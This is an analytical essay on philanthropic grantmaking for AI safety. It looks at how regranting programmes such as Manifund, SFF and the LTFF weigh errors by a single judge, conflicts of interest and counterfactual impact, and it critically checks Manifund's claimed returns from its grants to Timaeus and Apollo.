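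The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is at the other extreme, since every recommender at least skims every application in a round. But recommenders talk to each other and trust some of the same experts, so their errors aren't independent. If five judges always made the same errors, the bad project's chance of approval would be 16% whether it needed one vote or a majority. The "correlated mistakes" that Mowshowitz complains about therefore weaken the curse, but they also make a committee less useful as a safeguard.

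The size of the possible loss matters too. Suppose five regrantors consider a project worth −1 in the model, and the only harm would be wasting the $50,000 grant. The average loss is $29,000. If the project would also undo $5 million worth of good work, the average loss is about $2.9 million, even though the grant is the same size. Austin Chen and Jeff Kaufman's disagreement about how often grants do serious harm is therefore largely a disagreement about how much the curse matters.

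A tight budget works like a stricter cut-off, because regrantors must turn down projects that seem only slightly good. Budgets did little to screen out such projects in SFF's 2021 round, when recommenders had more money than any one of them would have spent. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also had a low cut-off in 2022, when it had plenty of money.

| Fund | Whose approval could be enough | What could stop the grant |
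|---|---|---|
| Future Fund regrants | Any of more than 100 regrantors | Staff screening for harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community |
| Manifund regrants | Any regrantor with enough budget | Staff check of legality and charitable mission |
| SFF rounds | Any recommender with enough money to direct | The funders; other recommenders can only argue or disown the grant |
| SFF speculation grants | Any of about 40 speculators | The fund's managers, according to Habryka |
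| LTFF | Usually one manager by 2023, with a second look from the chair | Low scores from colleagues, if they scored the application |
| Lightcone Commons | Any funder, or an evaluator whom a funder trusts | Funders can withdraw their own money; Habryka can refuse to process a payment |

The Future Fund had the most people who could approve a grant, but also the broadest staff check. Beckstead and colleagues reported that this check stopped a few regrants that looked harmful or inappropriate. They admitted it may also have stopped worthwhile grants whose risks they were unsure about. This is only modest evidence that regrantors seldom propose dangerous projects, because the staff were judging their own programme by how the grants looked at the time.

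The LTFF was less exposed to the curse than the others. When several managers scored an application, the fund averaged their scores, which is among the safest rules in the model. When only one manager looked closely, the fund had roughly the error rate of a single judge, which is higher than a committee's but far lower than the rate when any of twenty people can approve the same application.

Lightcone Commons looks the most exposed to this problem, because nobody can veto another funder's grant and all the evaluators can read the same applications. The platform also imported live applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. This saves applicants work but puts each project in front of more people. However, *Lightcone Commons* says that evaluators can see each other's funding priorities by default, so an evaluator who is alone in liking a project can find that out before recommending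 it and ask the others why.

### Projects that other funders have refused

The same problem arises when funders see a project one after another. Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch, says a new funder often can't tell whether earlier funders rejected a project for good reasons, rejected it for bad ones, found it unsuitable for their fund, or never looked at it.

A commenter on the post, Niki Kotsenko, asked what share of rejections were for lack of money, since such a rejection isn't evidence of a project's quality. Nobody gave figures, but the share makes a large difference in the model. Suppose half of all projects are worth +1 and half are worth −1. A project that one judge approves has an 84% chance of being good. If another funder with an equally capable judge has already rejected it on its merits, the two opinions cancel out and the chance falls to 50%. But if that funder turns away half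 of its applicants at random for lack of money and judges only the rest, a rejection for an unknown reason lowers the chance only to 77%.

A regrantor who never asks about earlier refusals will therefore be overconfident, but treating every refusal as decisive would mean missing good projects. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suggested deferring more to other funders in fields where most of them investigate for themselves than in fields where they mostly copy each other. If four funders follow the first one's refusal, the five refusals may reflect only one independent judgment.

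Scott Alexander proposed a private channel where grantmakers could ask each other about applicants. Zhang replied that the LTFF was working on something similar. Caleb Parikh added that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been exchanging information for about a year, but that data protection made this hard for most applications. Chen pointed out that a fund that makes grants in rounds can send out 40 names at once, whereas a fund that decides every week has to interrupt people for each grant. He suggested a deadline, such as 48 hours, after which the grant would go ahead.

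Zhang's view of what funders should share is sensible, because it gives the next funder information it couldn't easily get. He wouldn't tell another funder that a proposal fell below his fund's bar, or pass on an opinion of published work that the other funder could read for itself. He would share an outside expert's opinion in a field the other funder doesn't know. After investigating someone's character, he would share what he had been told if he had permission, and otherwise only his own conclusion, which would leave the other funder without the evidence for it. One commenter was uneasy about funders sharing anything they wouldn't also tell the applicant. This is a fair objection, because an applicant can't correct a false rumour they have never heard.

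### Discretion and committees in research funding

None of the AI safety funds has published a comparison of one person's choices with a committee's. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) makes this comparison for ARPA-E, the US government's agency for risky energy research. Outside experts score each proposal from 1 to 5. A programme director, who is a technical expert hired for three years, then decides which proposals to recommend and doesn't have to follow the scores. The head of the agency nearly always accepts the director's recommendations.

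The study covers 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. Directors selected 31% of them. Goldstein and Kearney called a selected proposal "promoted" if it would not have been chosen on average review score alone. If a director picked nine proposals in a programme, for example, the promoted ones were those that scored outside that programme's top nine. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. Choosing at random would have produced about 69%, so directors paid some attention to the scores but often departed from them.

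Directors tended to choose proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer. A higher top score made selection more likely, while a low bottom score made little difference once the top score was taken into account. SFF's allocation rule favours the same kind of project.

The promoted projects did about as well as the others on early measures of progress.

| Result | Share of all 165 projects | Promoted projects compared with others | Standard error |
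|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | 5.5 points lower | 7.6 points |
| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points higher | 11.6 points |
| Market progress, such as private investment or a new company | 32% | 3.1 points higher | 8.5 points |
| Any of these | 75% | 4.2 points higher | 7.1 points |

The comparisons adjust for the programme, the type of organisation and the size of the award. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out important ones. For the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points worse to 18 points better. When Goldstein and Kearney defined promotion by a proposal's lowest score instead of its average, promoted projects were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. This was the only one of their 15 main comparisons to pass the 5% significance threshold, and one such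 result could easily be due to chance.

The study couldn't follow the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected. It therefore shows no clear loss from the directors' unusual choices, but not whether a committee's choices would have done better. It also counted publications, patents and commercial progress, none of which would reveal a project that did harm. (Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.)

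The result applies only partly to regranting. An ARPA-E director reads about three expert reviews before deciding, while a regrantor may have none. Each proposal in the study also went to only one director, and a rejected applicant couldn't take it to 30 others with the same power, so the study doesn't test the unilateralist's curse. It best supports something like the LTFF's practice of siding with a strong supporter after colleagues had given their opinions. The US National Academies, which assessed ARPA-E in 2017, thought features such as the directors' autonomy helped the agency but didn't guarantee success.

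Committees aren't very reliable either. Goldstein and Kearney review several studies of the National Institutes of Health, where panels score proposals. One study, covering nearly 30 years of grants, found that those with better scores tended to produce more publications and citations. A later analysis of the same data found that scores predicted results only among the very best-scoring grants, and a study of one of the institutes found no relationship. In a separate experiment, reviewers gave more novel proposals lower scores. A well-informed person may therefore lose little by overruling a panel's ranking of decent proposals. But the studies of scores and results cover only grants that panels approved, so they can't measure how well panels keep out bad ones, which critics of regranting care about most.

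### Conflicts of interest

One-person approval makes the most sense when a regrantor knows the applicant well, which is also when friendship is most likely to affect the decision. Recusal is difficult then, because there may be nobody else who knows enough to decide. ARPA-E has enough staff to avoid this problem. When a director has a conflict, another director runs the review and manages the project if it wins funding.

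SFF has a similar solution, since a recommender with a conflict can't fund the organisation but the others can. The Future Fund left the decision with the regrantor and had its staff screen for conflicts. The LTFF's most obvious conflict was that its chair worked for its largest donor, Open Philanthropy. In 2023 EA Funds announced that the chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund would step down, and that it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy. It hoped, among other things, that this would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

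Lightcone Commons announced no recusal rule at its launch, and its evaluators have close ties to likely applicants. One evaluator, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and another, Nate Soares, is its president. SFF's recommenders have supported the institute generously. Habryka personally selects the evaluators, except those funders bring, and is one himself. He also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, another large SFF grantee. There is no sign that any of them has recommended money for their own organisation, but under the published rules, it is up to funders to notice if they do.

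The visible rankings help funders with this. But evaluators can restrict who reads their reasoning and use a pseudonym, which would hide their connections. Habryka expects new funders to trust pseudonymous evaluators with less money.

The problem with the evaluators' 2% fee is that it rewards them for directing more money. It gives them no reason to favour people they know, because the fee is the same whoever receives the money. When an evaluator already works for the funder, Habryka suggests paying the fee to their employer or waiving it.

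The two problems came up together when the LTFF tentatively committed $2 million to the platform's first round. The standard fees would have been $60,000 for the platform and $40,000 for evaluators. Lightcone waived both, and EA Funds said this was to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest. The commenter who had objected that bias mattered more than fees welcomed the waiver, but expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. They thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

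That objection is right, since the waiver removed a $100,000 incentive and did not settle who would get the $2 million. But EA Funds had a good reason to keep the same people involved, because donors had given the money trusting the LTFF managers' judgment. Handing it to strangers would have avoided the personal ties but lost that judgment. A less drastic remedy would be to list each evaluator's ties to an applicant beside the recommendation, so that funders could give it less weight.

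### Public and secret regrantors

When the Future Fund launched its regranting programme, it said it had no plans to publish the list of regrantors. Ryan Carey objected to a public list because it would help someone with a harmful project find a willing regrantor. His objection follows from the model, because a public list lets applicants choose how many regrantors to try.

Even very strict regrantors would offer limited protection. Suppose each of 100 regrantors approves a project only if they estimate its value at more than 2. Each would have about a 1 in 740 chance of approving a project worth −1, but if the applicant approached all 100, there would be a 13% chance that at least one would approve it. An applicant could also tailor the pitch. Another commenter, Gavin, imagined someone reading a regrantor's entire blog to work out what to say. He had heard from a former grantmaker who left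 partly because so many people were trying to win favour, and Gavin said he would probably refuse to do the job publicly himself.

Keeping regrantors secret makes it harder for people without contacts to get money. The commenter aogara wondered about a compromise, but accepted the Future Fund's policy after Zhang pointed out that such people could apply to the LTFF. Gavin likewise thought the Future Fund's open call had balanced its secret regrantors. Both answers depend on somebody running an open application process, and the Future Fund had no immediate plans for another open call. Gavin also suggested that regrantors could anonymously publish what they were looking for, with a form attached. That would help strangers apply without exposing regrantors to lobbying, but it wouldn't let outsiders see which regrantors were funding their own friends.

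For that, outsiders need to know who approved each grant, which doesn't require a public list of regrantors. A fund could keep its current regrantors' names private and name the regrantor behind each grant some months after it is made. The most active regrantors would soon become known, but applicants would find it harder to approach all of them at once.

Manifund publishes both its regrantors' names and their grants. This probably works well for a $600 trip to a conference, where favouritism is a bigger worry than harm. For projects that could do serious damage, a public list of regrantors needs a stronger central check than a secret list does, but the check Manifund describes publicly is narrower than the Future Fund's was.

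## How the funded projects turned out, and whether others would have paid

Manifund's public pages show who received money and why, but somebody still has to check what the recipients did with it. Only one outside rating of individual grants from a fast fund seems to exist, and it covers 23 grants the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made in 2018 and 2019.

### Twenty-three early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked at the first two rounds under the team that began funding speculative projects by individuals. The grantees had had about two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google and two discussion forums for each grantee and judged whether the project had gone better or worse than expected.

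| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, with 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere couldn't judge another six, so the success rate was between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if all six succeeded. Sempere first assumed that grants with no visible results had failed, but then followed up some of the grants and found work that was unpublished or hard to find, so 48% is probably too low.

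The ratings measure whether grantees did roughly what they had set out to do. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $39,000. The average views on his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant better than expected. Sempere added that the outcome that matters, whether the videos produce researchers or donors, is hard to measure. He rated a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow, as good as expected because it kept the centre open until it could cover its own costs. He thought the case for the centre's impact was about the same as three years earlier.

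Sempere also found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. That is some evidence against paying people to change careers, which the LTFF did often. But a fund that supported only experienced people would miss anyone who couldn't afford to gain experience unpaid.

This was one person's quick judgment, and it left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. Sempere found the success rate disappointing but thought it might be appropriate for a fund that takes risks. The rate is consistent with either view, because the ratings don't show how large the successes were. The grants date from before 2022, when the LTFF had the most money and its lowest known cut-off.

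### A video game from the richest year

In July 2022 the LTFF approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off. A critic later found almost nothing the grant had produced and called for a thorough review of the fund's past grants. The manager who had assessed the application replied that the grant was a high-variance bet and that they probably wouldn't fund it again, partly because money had become scarcer and partly because nothing good had come of it.

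The critic picked a grant that looked bad, so it is weak evidence about the average grant. The critic also reported finding many others, some worse, among grants to digital creators, career changers and independent researchers without published papers, but didn't count them or compare them with the successes.

The fund's replies are more useful for showing what it checked. Grantees signed an agreement and sent a progress report every six months. In this case the fund had not made later instalments depend on results. One manager said they would now try to set such conditions for a similar grant, but that agreeing on the criteria could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. This manager was also reluctant to reclaim money for poor progress unless both sides had defined good progress beforehand. The manager believed the developer had put in the promised hours.

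Even a finished game would have been hard to judge. In the same discussion, people argued about *Universal Paperclips*, a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. More than 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days. One person didn't know of anybody who had started working on AI safety because of it. Another knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through it and guessed that it was worth more than $100,000, but neither of them had done a survey.

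One reply warned donors not to expect anything like the analysis that the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health. In another, the writer said that better public reviews of past grants would be among their top priorities for the LTFF if there were more time. The progress reports already contained the material for such reviews, but the managers were too busy to use it.

### What an outside evaluator checked

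In November 2023, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, assessed the LTFF's grantmaking in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. It recommended the LTFF and promised it half the money from a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Its researchers thought the LTFF attracted good applicants, had a sound basic process for choosing among them and could use more money. They knew of no clearly better option for donors, but wanted the LTFF to record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster.

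Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, compared the LTFF with a fund run by Longview Philanthropy. Townsend judged that Longview's process had less room for improvement, but that a donation to the LTFF was more likely to pay for something that would otherwise go unfunded, because Longview often supported projects that Open Philanthropy or Longview's own wealthy clients would have paid for. This is one of the few outside opinions on the counterfactual effect of a fast fund. But it is based on the kinds of projects each fund supported, and nobody followed up rejected applicants to see whether they found money elsewhere.

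The researchers had about ten working days per organisation, including planning and internal discussion. They couldn't tell whether an extra dollar did more good at the LTFF or at Longview. Giving What We Can and the LTFF also shared a host charity, Effective Ventures, at the time. The recommendation is therefore decent evidence that the LTFF chose grants in a reasonable way, but weak evidence about what those grants achieved.

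That recommendation lapsed when the LTFF closed in 2026, and Longview was closing its fund too. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can approached eight potential replacements for evaluation and that only one, Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready. It doesn't name the other seven or give their reasons, though some may have been too new. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of its Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when the fund should have some grants to evaluate.

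### Manifund's choices of its best and worst regrants

Manifund has published more about its results than the other regranting programmes. In 2025 Jesse Richardson, who had recently joined its staff, picked three regrants he liked and three he thought were a poor fit for the programme. He called these low-confidence opinions.

The largest of the poor fits was a $250,000 grant from Dan Hendrycks to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which he runs. Richardson liked the project but thought a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's work could give to it directly. The second was $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to the research group Epoch AI to pilot a test of advanced AI models. The details were confidential, and Richardson worried that companies could use such tests to make their models more capable. The third was $100,000 for SaferAI, which Richardson thought might be growing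 too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

These three regrants make up more than a tenth of the money Manifund's regrantors had given by mid-2026. Richardson judged them a poor fit for regranting, but didn't call them failures. Austin Chen noted that they were mostly large grants from a single very busy regrantor to organisations that already had money. Adam Gleave, who made the SaferAI grant, still supported it, partly because SaferAI couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. If that is right, the grant may have had a larger counterfactual effect than some of the successful ones.

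Richardson's favourites included a 2024 review of AI safety research, for which Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd gave $9,000. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after a staff member saw Manifund's post about it, and other donors gave $12,000. The review came out, but it got less attention from readers than the previous year's, and Nanda was less convinced than Richardson that the grant had been especially good. The planned version for policymakers never appeared. Manifund published this mixed result.

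In 2026, when Manifund was raising money for the next round, it listed only successes.

| Project | Regrants | What followed | Other money at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, from August 2023 | Grew and merged into Resolution | None, but had applied elsewhere |
| Rob Long | $7,200, October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI, which assessed the possible welfare of Claude Opus 4 | Hadn't asked for any |
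| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000, July 2023 | Built widely used tools for studying the inside of AI models | None for Neuronpedia |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000, January 2024 | Became a standard test of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models | Unclear |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, from September 2023 | Grew to five full-time staff and covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek early | No outside grants |
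| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | Grew to about 40 people and tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic | About $2M |

The six rows account for about $741,000, or 15% of the money. They come from 331 grants to 201 projects, and Manifund chose them knowing how they had turned out. It had also asked an AI tool to rank all its regrants, and used the tool's top five and its eighth. If one early AI safety project in 30 did this well no matter who funded it, there would be six or seven such successes among 201 projects on average. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the list doesn't show that regrantors choose better than anyone else.

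A good result can change people's opinion of a grant. When Manifund called the grant to Hendrycks's own organisation a poor fit, he objected that his earlier grant for the WMDP benchmark had similar characteristics and had simply had more time to produce results. A year later, Manifund counted the WMDP grant among its best.

### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund argues that one success, Timaeus, has already justified the cost of the whole programme. Timaeus started as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, a new research organisation. The foundation Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant.

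Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the 2023 regrants as an early investment in a startup. It credits Timaeus with $32 million, 20% of Resolution's grant, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in total in 2023, which gives a return of 53 times. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 is now worth $7.6 million, more than Manifund's stated regranting budget to date of $5.2 million.

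If *c* is Timaeus's share of the credit for Resolution's grant, the regrants are worth

*c* × $160M × ($143,000 / $599,700), or about *c* × $38M.

They repay the $5.2 million only if *c* is above about 14%. Manifund calls 20% conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Resolution names seven founders, four of them from Timaeus and three from the UK AI Security Institute. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as supporting "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving", who came from the institute, and doesn't mention Timaeus. A share of 5% or 50% would be about as defensible as 20%.

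Not all of the $160 million is certain either. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the organisation needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets 20%, as Manifund assumes | $7.6M |
| 20%, counting only the $108M base | $5.2M |
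| 10% | $3.8M |
| 20%, shared by dollars with the 2025 grants | $1.1M |
| 20%, shared by dollars and counting only the base | $0.8M |

In the last two rows, donors share the credit differently. Manifund reports that Coefficient gave Timaeus another $3.5 million in two grants in 2025. If every dollar from 2023 and 2025 gets equal credit, the regrants, which supplied 3.5% of the money, get 3.5% of the $32 million, or about $1.1 million. Including the money Timaeus raised in 2024 would lower that figure slightly. With credit shared this way, the regrants repay the whole programme only if Timaeus deserves 93% of the credit for Resolution's grant.

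An equal split probably gives the first donors too little credit, since they took more risk. But Manifund's method is too generous to them, even by startup standards. It assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself in each round, but ignores that selling new shares shrinks earlier investors' stakes. If Timaeus had sold 20% each year from 2023 to 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept only 51% of their original stake after the three later rounds. The regrants would then be worth $3.9 million instead of $7.6 million.

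### Why later funding isn't impact

A bigger problem with the startup comparison is that Coefficient's grant doesn't measure the value of what Timaeus has already done. An investor who pays $32 million for a fifth of a company thinks the whole company is worth $160 million. Coefficient's grant instead pays for future research, and if that research fails, the field will have spent up to $160 million and got little for it. Follow-on funding shows that another funder expects good results, but the funding itself is a cost.

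The benefit also depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with the money. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* says that "projects are only as good as their counterfactual". If the $32 million does 10% more good at Resolution than it would have done in Coefficient's next-best grants, the gain is worth $3.2 million, and the regrantors' share is about $760,000 by Manifund's own split. If it does less good, their share is negative. Coefficient says staff time limits it more than money does, so it may not have had to give up anything soon to make the grant. The gain could then be much larger, but it would still depend on Resolution's research.

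Later funders' decisions also aren't independent of earlier ones. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, told Manifund that the public regrants helped other funders see who was backing the project, and he was "pretty sure" they played a significant role in winning later grants. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money partly because Evan Hubinger had, its grant is weaker evidence that Hubinger chose well.

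What Timaeus found out is more relevant. The regrantors had paid for a test of whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a funding request from 2024, reports that the team had detected sudden changes during the training of small models and hidden stages of development in larger ones. It concluded that the approach was viable. Gleave thought the team had worked very well and had made the topic more popular, but he hadn't studied the research in depth and was somewhat sceptical of theories of this kind. (He advised Timaeus informally, and Hoogland worked from his organisation's offices.)

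For that second project, Timaeus asked for $670,000 and received $80,680 through Manifund. In August 2026 Hoogland reported on the four studies it proposed. The team never did one of them and never built the detector for hidden behaviour that another was meant to produce. A third led to a position paper and further research, and parts of the last went into a paper that the UK AI Security Institute funded. Hoogland attributed these outcomes to the missing money and changed priorities. This looks like an ordinary research record with some useful results, which the $160 million figure does not show.

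Manifund applies the same reasoning to Apollo. It estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026 and infers a roughly tenfold return on the regrants. But investors expect to make money, so their investment is even weaker evidence about Apollo's effect on safety than a foundation's grant would be.

### Which projects would have found money anyway

Timaeus told Manifund in its 2023 application that it had no other funding yet but had sent similar but broader requests to SFF and Lightspeed Grants. SFF gave it $455,000 a few months later. Manifund has acknowledged that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding without the regrants. The regrants' most likely effect was therefore to let the team start several months sooner, which Hoogland confirms.

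There was also some chance that the team would have given up. Suppose Timaeus did equally valuable work in each of the 36 months before its merger. Without the regrants, say it had a 90% chance of starting three months later and a 10% chance of never starting. The regrants then bought an average of

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 36 = 6.3 months

of its work, or about a sixth of the total. More than half of that comes from the small chance that Timaeus would never have existed. If that chance was only 1%, the regrants bought 3.3 months, or about a tenth. Either result is a respectable return on $143,000, if the work was good. The fact that SFF paid later therefore weakens Manifund's argument less than its use of $160 million as a measure of success does.

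Apollo is a much weaker case. Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given it about $2 million, and Manifund itself finds this regrant less exciting than some of the others. Without the extra $335,000, Apollo might have grown more slowly, or another funder might have supplied the money. In the second case, the regrantors in effect paid for whatever that funder did with the money instead. Their money isn't wasted if that funder had equally good projects waiting, but they can't also claim credit for Apollo's results.

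The case for a counterfactual effect is strongest for the smallest regrants. Long, who hadn't asked anyone for money, later called his grant "absolutely clutch". Neuronpedia had no funding when Chen and Marcus Abramovitch gave it $2,500. It began as a game and wasn't yet building the tools that later made it successful. Bloom had already worked independently for six months, and a regrant paid for six more. ChinaTalk's founder used his grant to do less paid consulting. Joel Becker had explained that most philanthropists were afraid to fund work on China.

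Together these four recipients got about $73,000, a tenth of the money in Manifund's list of successes. But it is hard to credit everything Eleos has done since to funding for five weeks of Long's salary. Long was already an expert with good contacts and might have founded Eleos anyway.

Small funders may now find it harder to make a difference by funding larger projects early. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute founded by the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, and took six weeks to confirm Resolution's grant. These are its showcase examples, and applicants with less impressive credentials may wait longer. Coefficient also expects to keep rejecting many good proposals so it can concentrate on the most important ones, which leaves plenty of room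 for regrantors to fund people they know who have good ideas for small projects, such as one needing $7,200.

### Funder chicken and paying early donors back

A project that several funders like can still have to wait for money because each funder holds back, hoping another will pay. Manifund calls this "funder chicken". Chen remembered a bit of it among regrantors over both Timaeus and Apollo, which everyone thought were obviously good.

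Suppose two funders have $100,000 each, and both think one project would do 10 units of good if it got $100,000. Each also has a favourite project that it thinks would do 6 units of good with $100,000, or 3 with $50,000, but that the other funder considers worthless. The table shows the total good from each outcome by one funder's estimate.

| | Other funder pays | Other funder waits |
|---|---|---|
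| This funder pays | 13, as they split the cost | 10 |
| This funder waits | 16 | 6 |

Each funder does best if the other pays while it waits. If both wait, the project gets nothing and each funder ends up with only 6. A funder should therefore pay at once if it is sure the other won't. But neither can be sure, so both may spend months finding out, and the applicant may take another job in the meantime.

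Funders can avoid this by agreeing how to split the cost. Lightcone Commons uses a formula that splits it in proportion to budgets. Townsend found that Longview had sized one grant using a calculation meant to prevent this kind of standoff. Neither method helps an applicant who needs an answer before the funders have talked.

Another idea is to repay early donors. In one proposal, a small funder gives a project $50,000 straight away. If Coefficient later gives the project $500,000, $50,000 of that goes back to the small funder, which can spend it again. Small funders currently have a reason to avoid projects that Coefficient is likely to support, and repayment would give them a reason to fund those projects first. SFF's speculation grants already work roughly like this within one fund, and the proposal would extend the idea to unconnected funders.

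This would help if small funders are faster than the large one and spend the returned money at least as well. But it would repay them for agreeing with Coefficient. A regrantor who backed Apollo would be repaid quickly, while one who backed an unusual project that no foundation ever funded would get nothing, however well the project turned out. The scheme would therefore work well for speeding up money that is coming anyway, but it would be a poor way to find neglected projects.

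Some people would prefer to repay anyone who funded an excellent project, whether or not a large funder joined in later. Manifund hopes for a similar system, a market where early donors could sell their share of the credit for a project and use the money for new grants. In such a market, Manifund's regrantors might have sold their stake in Timaeus when Timaeus merged. But the buyer would need a better measure of the stake's value than Resolution's grant. Otherwise, donors would compete to find projects that attract money instead of projects that do good.

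### What a fair test would need

None of these reviews compares people who received money with similar people who didn't. Because the LTFF scored its applications, reviewers could use the test Parker Whitfill suggested for the Future Fund, comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below. They could also measure displacement directly by asking the rejected applicants whether and when another funder had paid.

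The reviewers shouldn't know who got the money. Someone who knows that the LTFF backed a researcher may look harder for signs of success, or for signs of waste. One person could collect each applicant's work and remove any mention of funders before the reviewers rated it. That person would need to remove later grants too, or the reviewers would treat follow-on funding as an outcome. They would also have to ask applicants about unpublished work, which Sempere's searches missed.

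The comparison would need a fairly large sample. If half of the funded projects and a quarter of the rejected ones succeeded, about 55 of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. If 35% of the rejected ones succeeded, it would take about 170 of each. At its peak the LTFF made about 260 grants a year, so it might have enough cases, but many would be well above the cut-off and so less comparable with the rejected applications.

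Random sampling would prevent a fund from choosing its own examples, but it can easily miss rare successes. If a programme has six great successes among 201 projects, a random sample of 40 has a 26% chance of including none of them. A review of Manifund should therefore examine every success Manifund claims and a random sample of its other projects. Reviewers should also ask people in the field who had no part in the grant whether it did any harm, because grantees are unlikely to report harm in their own updates. None of the existing reviews looked for it systematically.

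Cost is a weak reason not to review past grants. One suggestion was to spend 2% of a fund's money on outside reviews, which would give a fund granting $1 million a year $60,000 to examine three years of grants. Privacy is a bigger problem. Sempere kept the individual ratings private because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and rejected applicants never agreed to have strangers study them. A fund could publish only the overall results and ask for permission on the application form. The Transformative AI Fund is new enough to start doing that before its 2027 evaluation.
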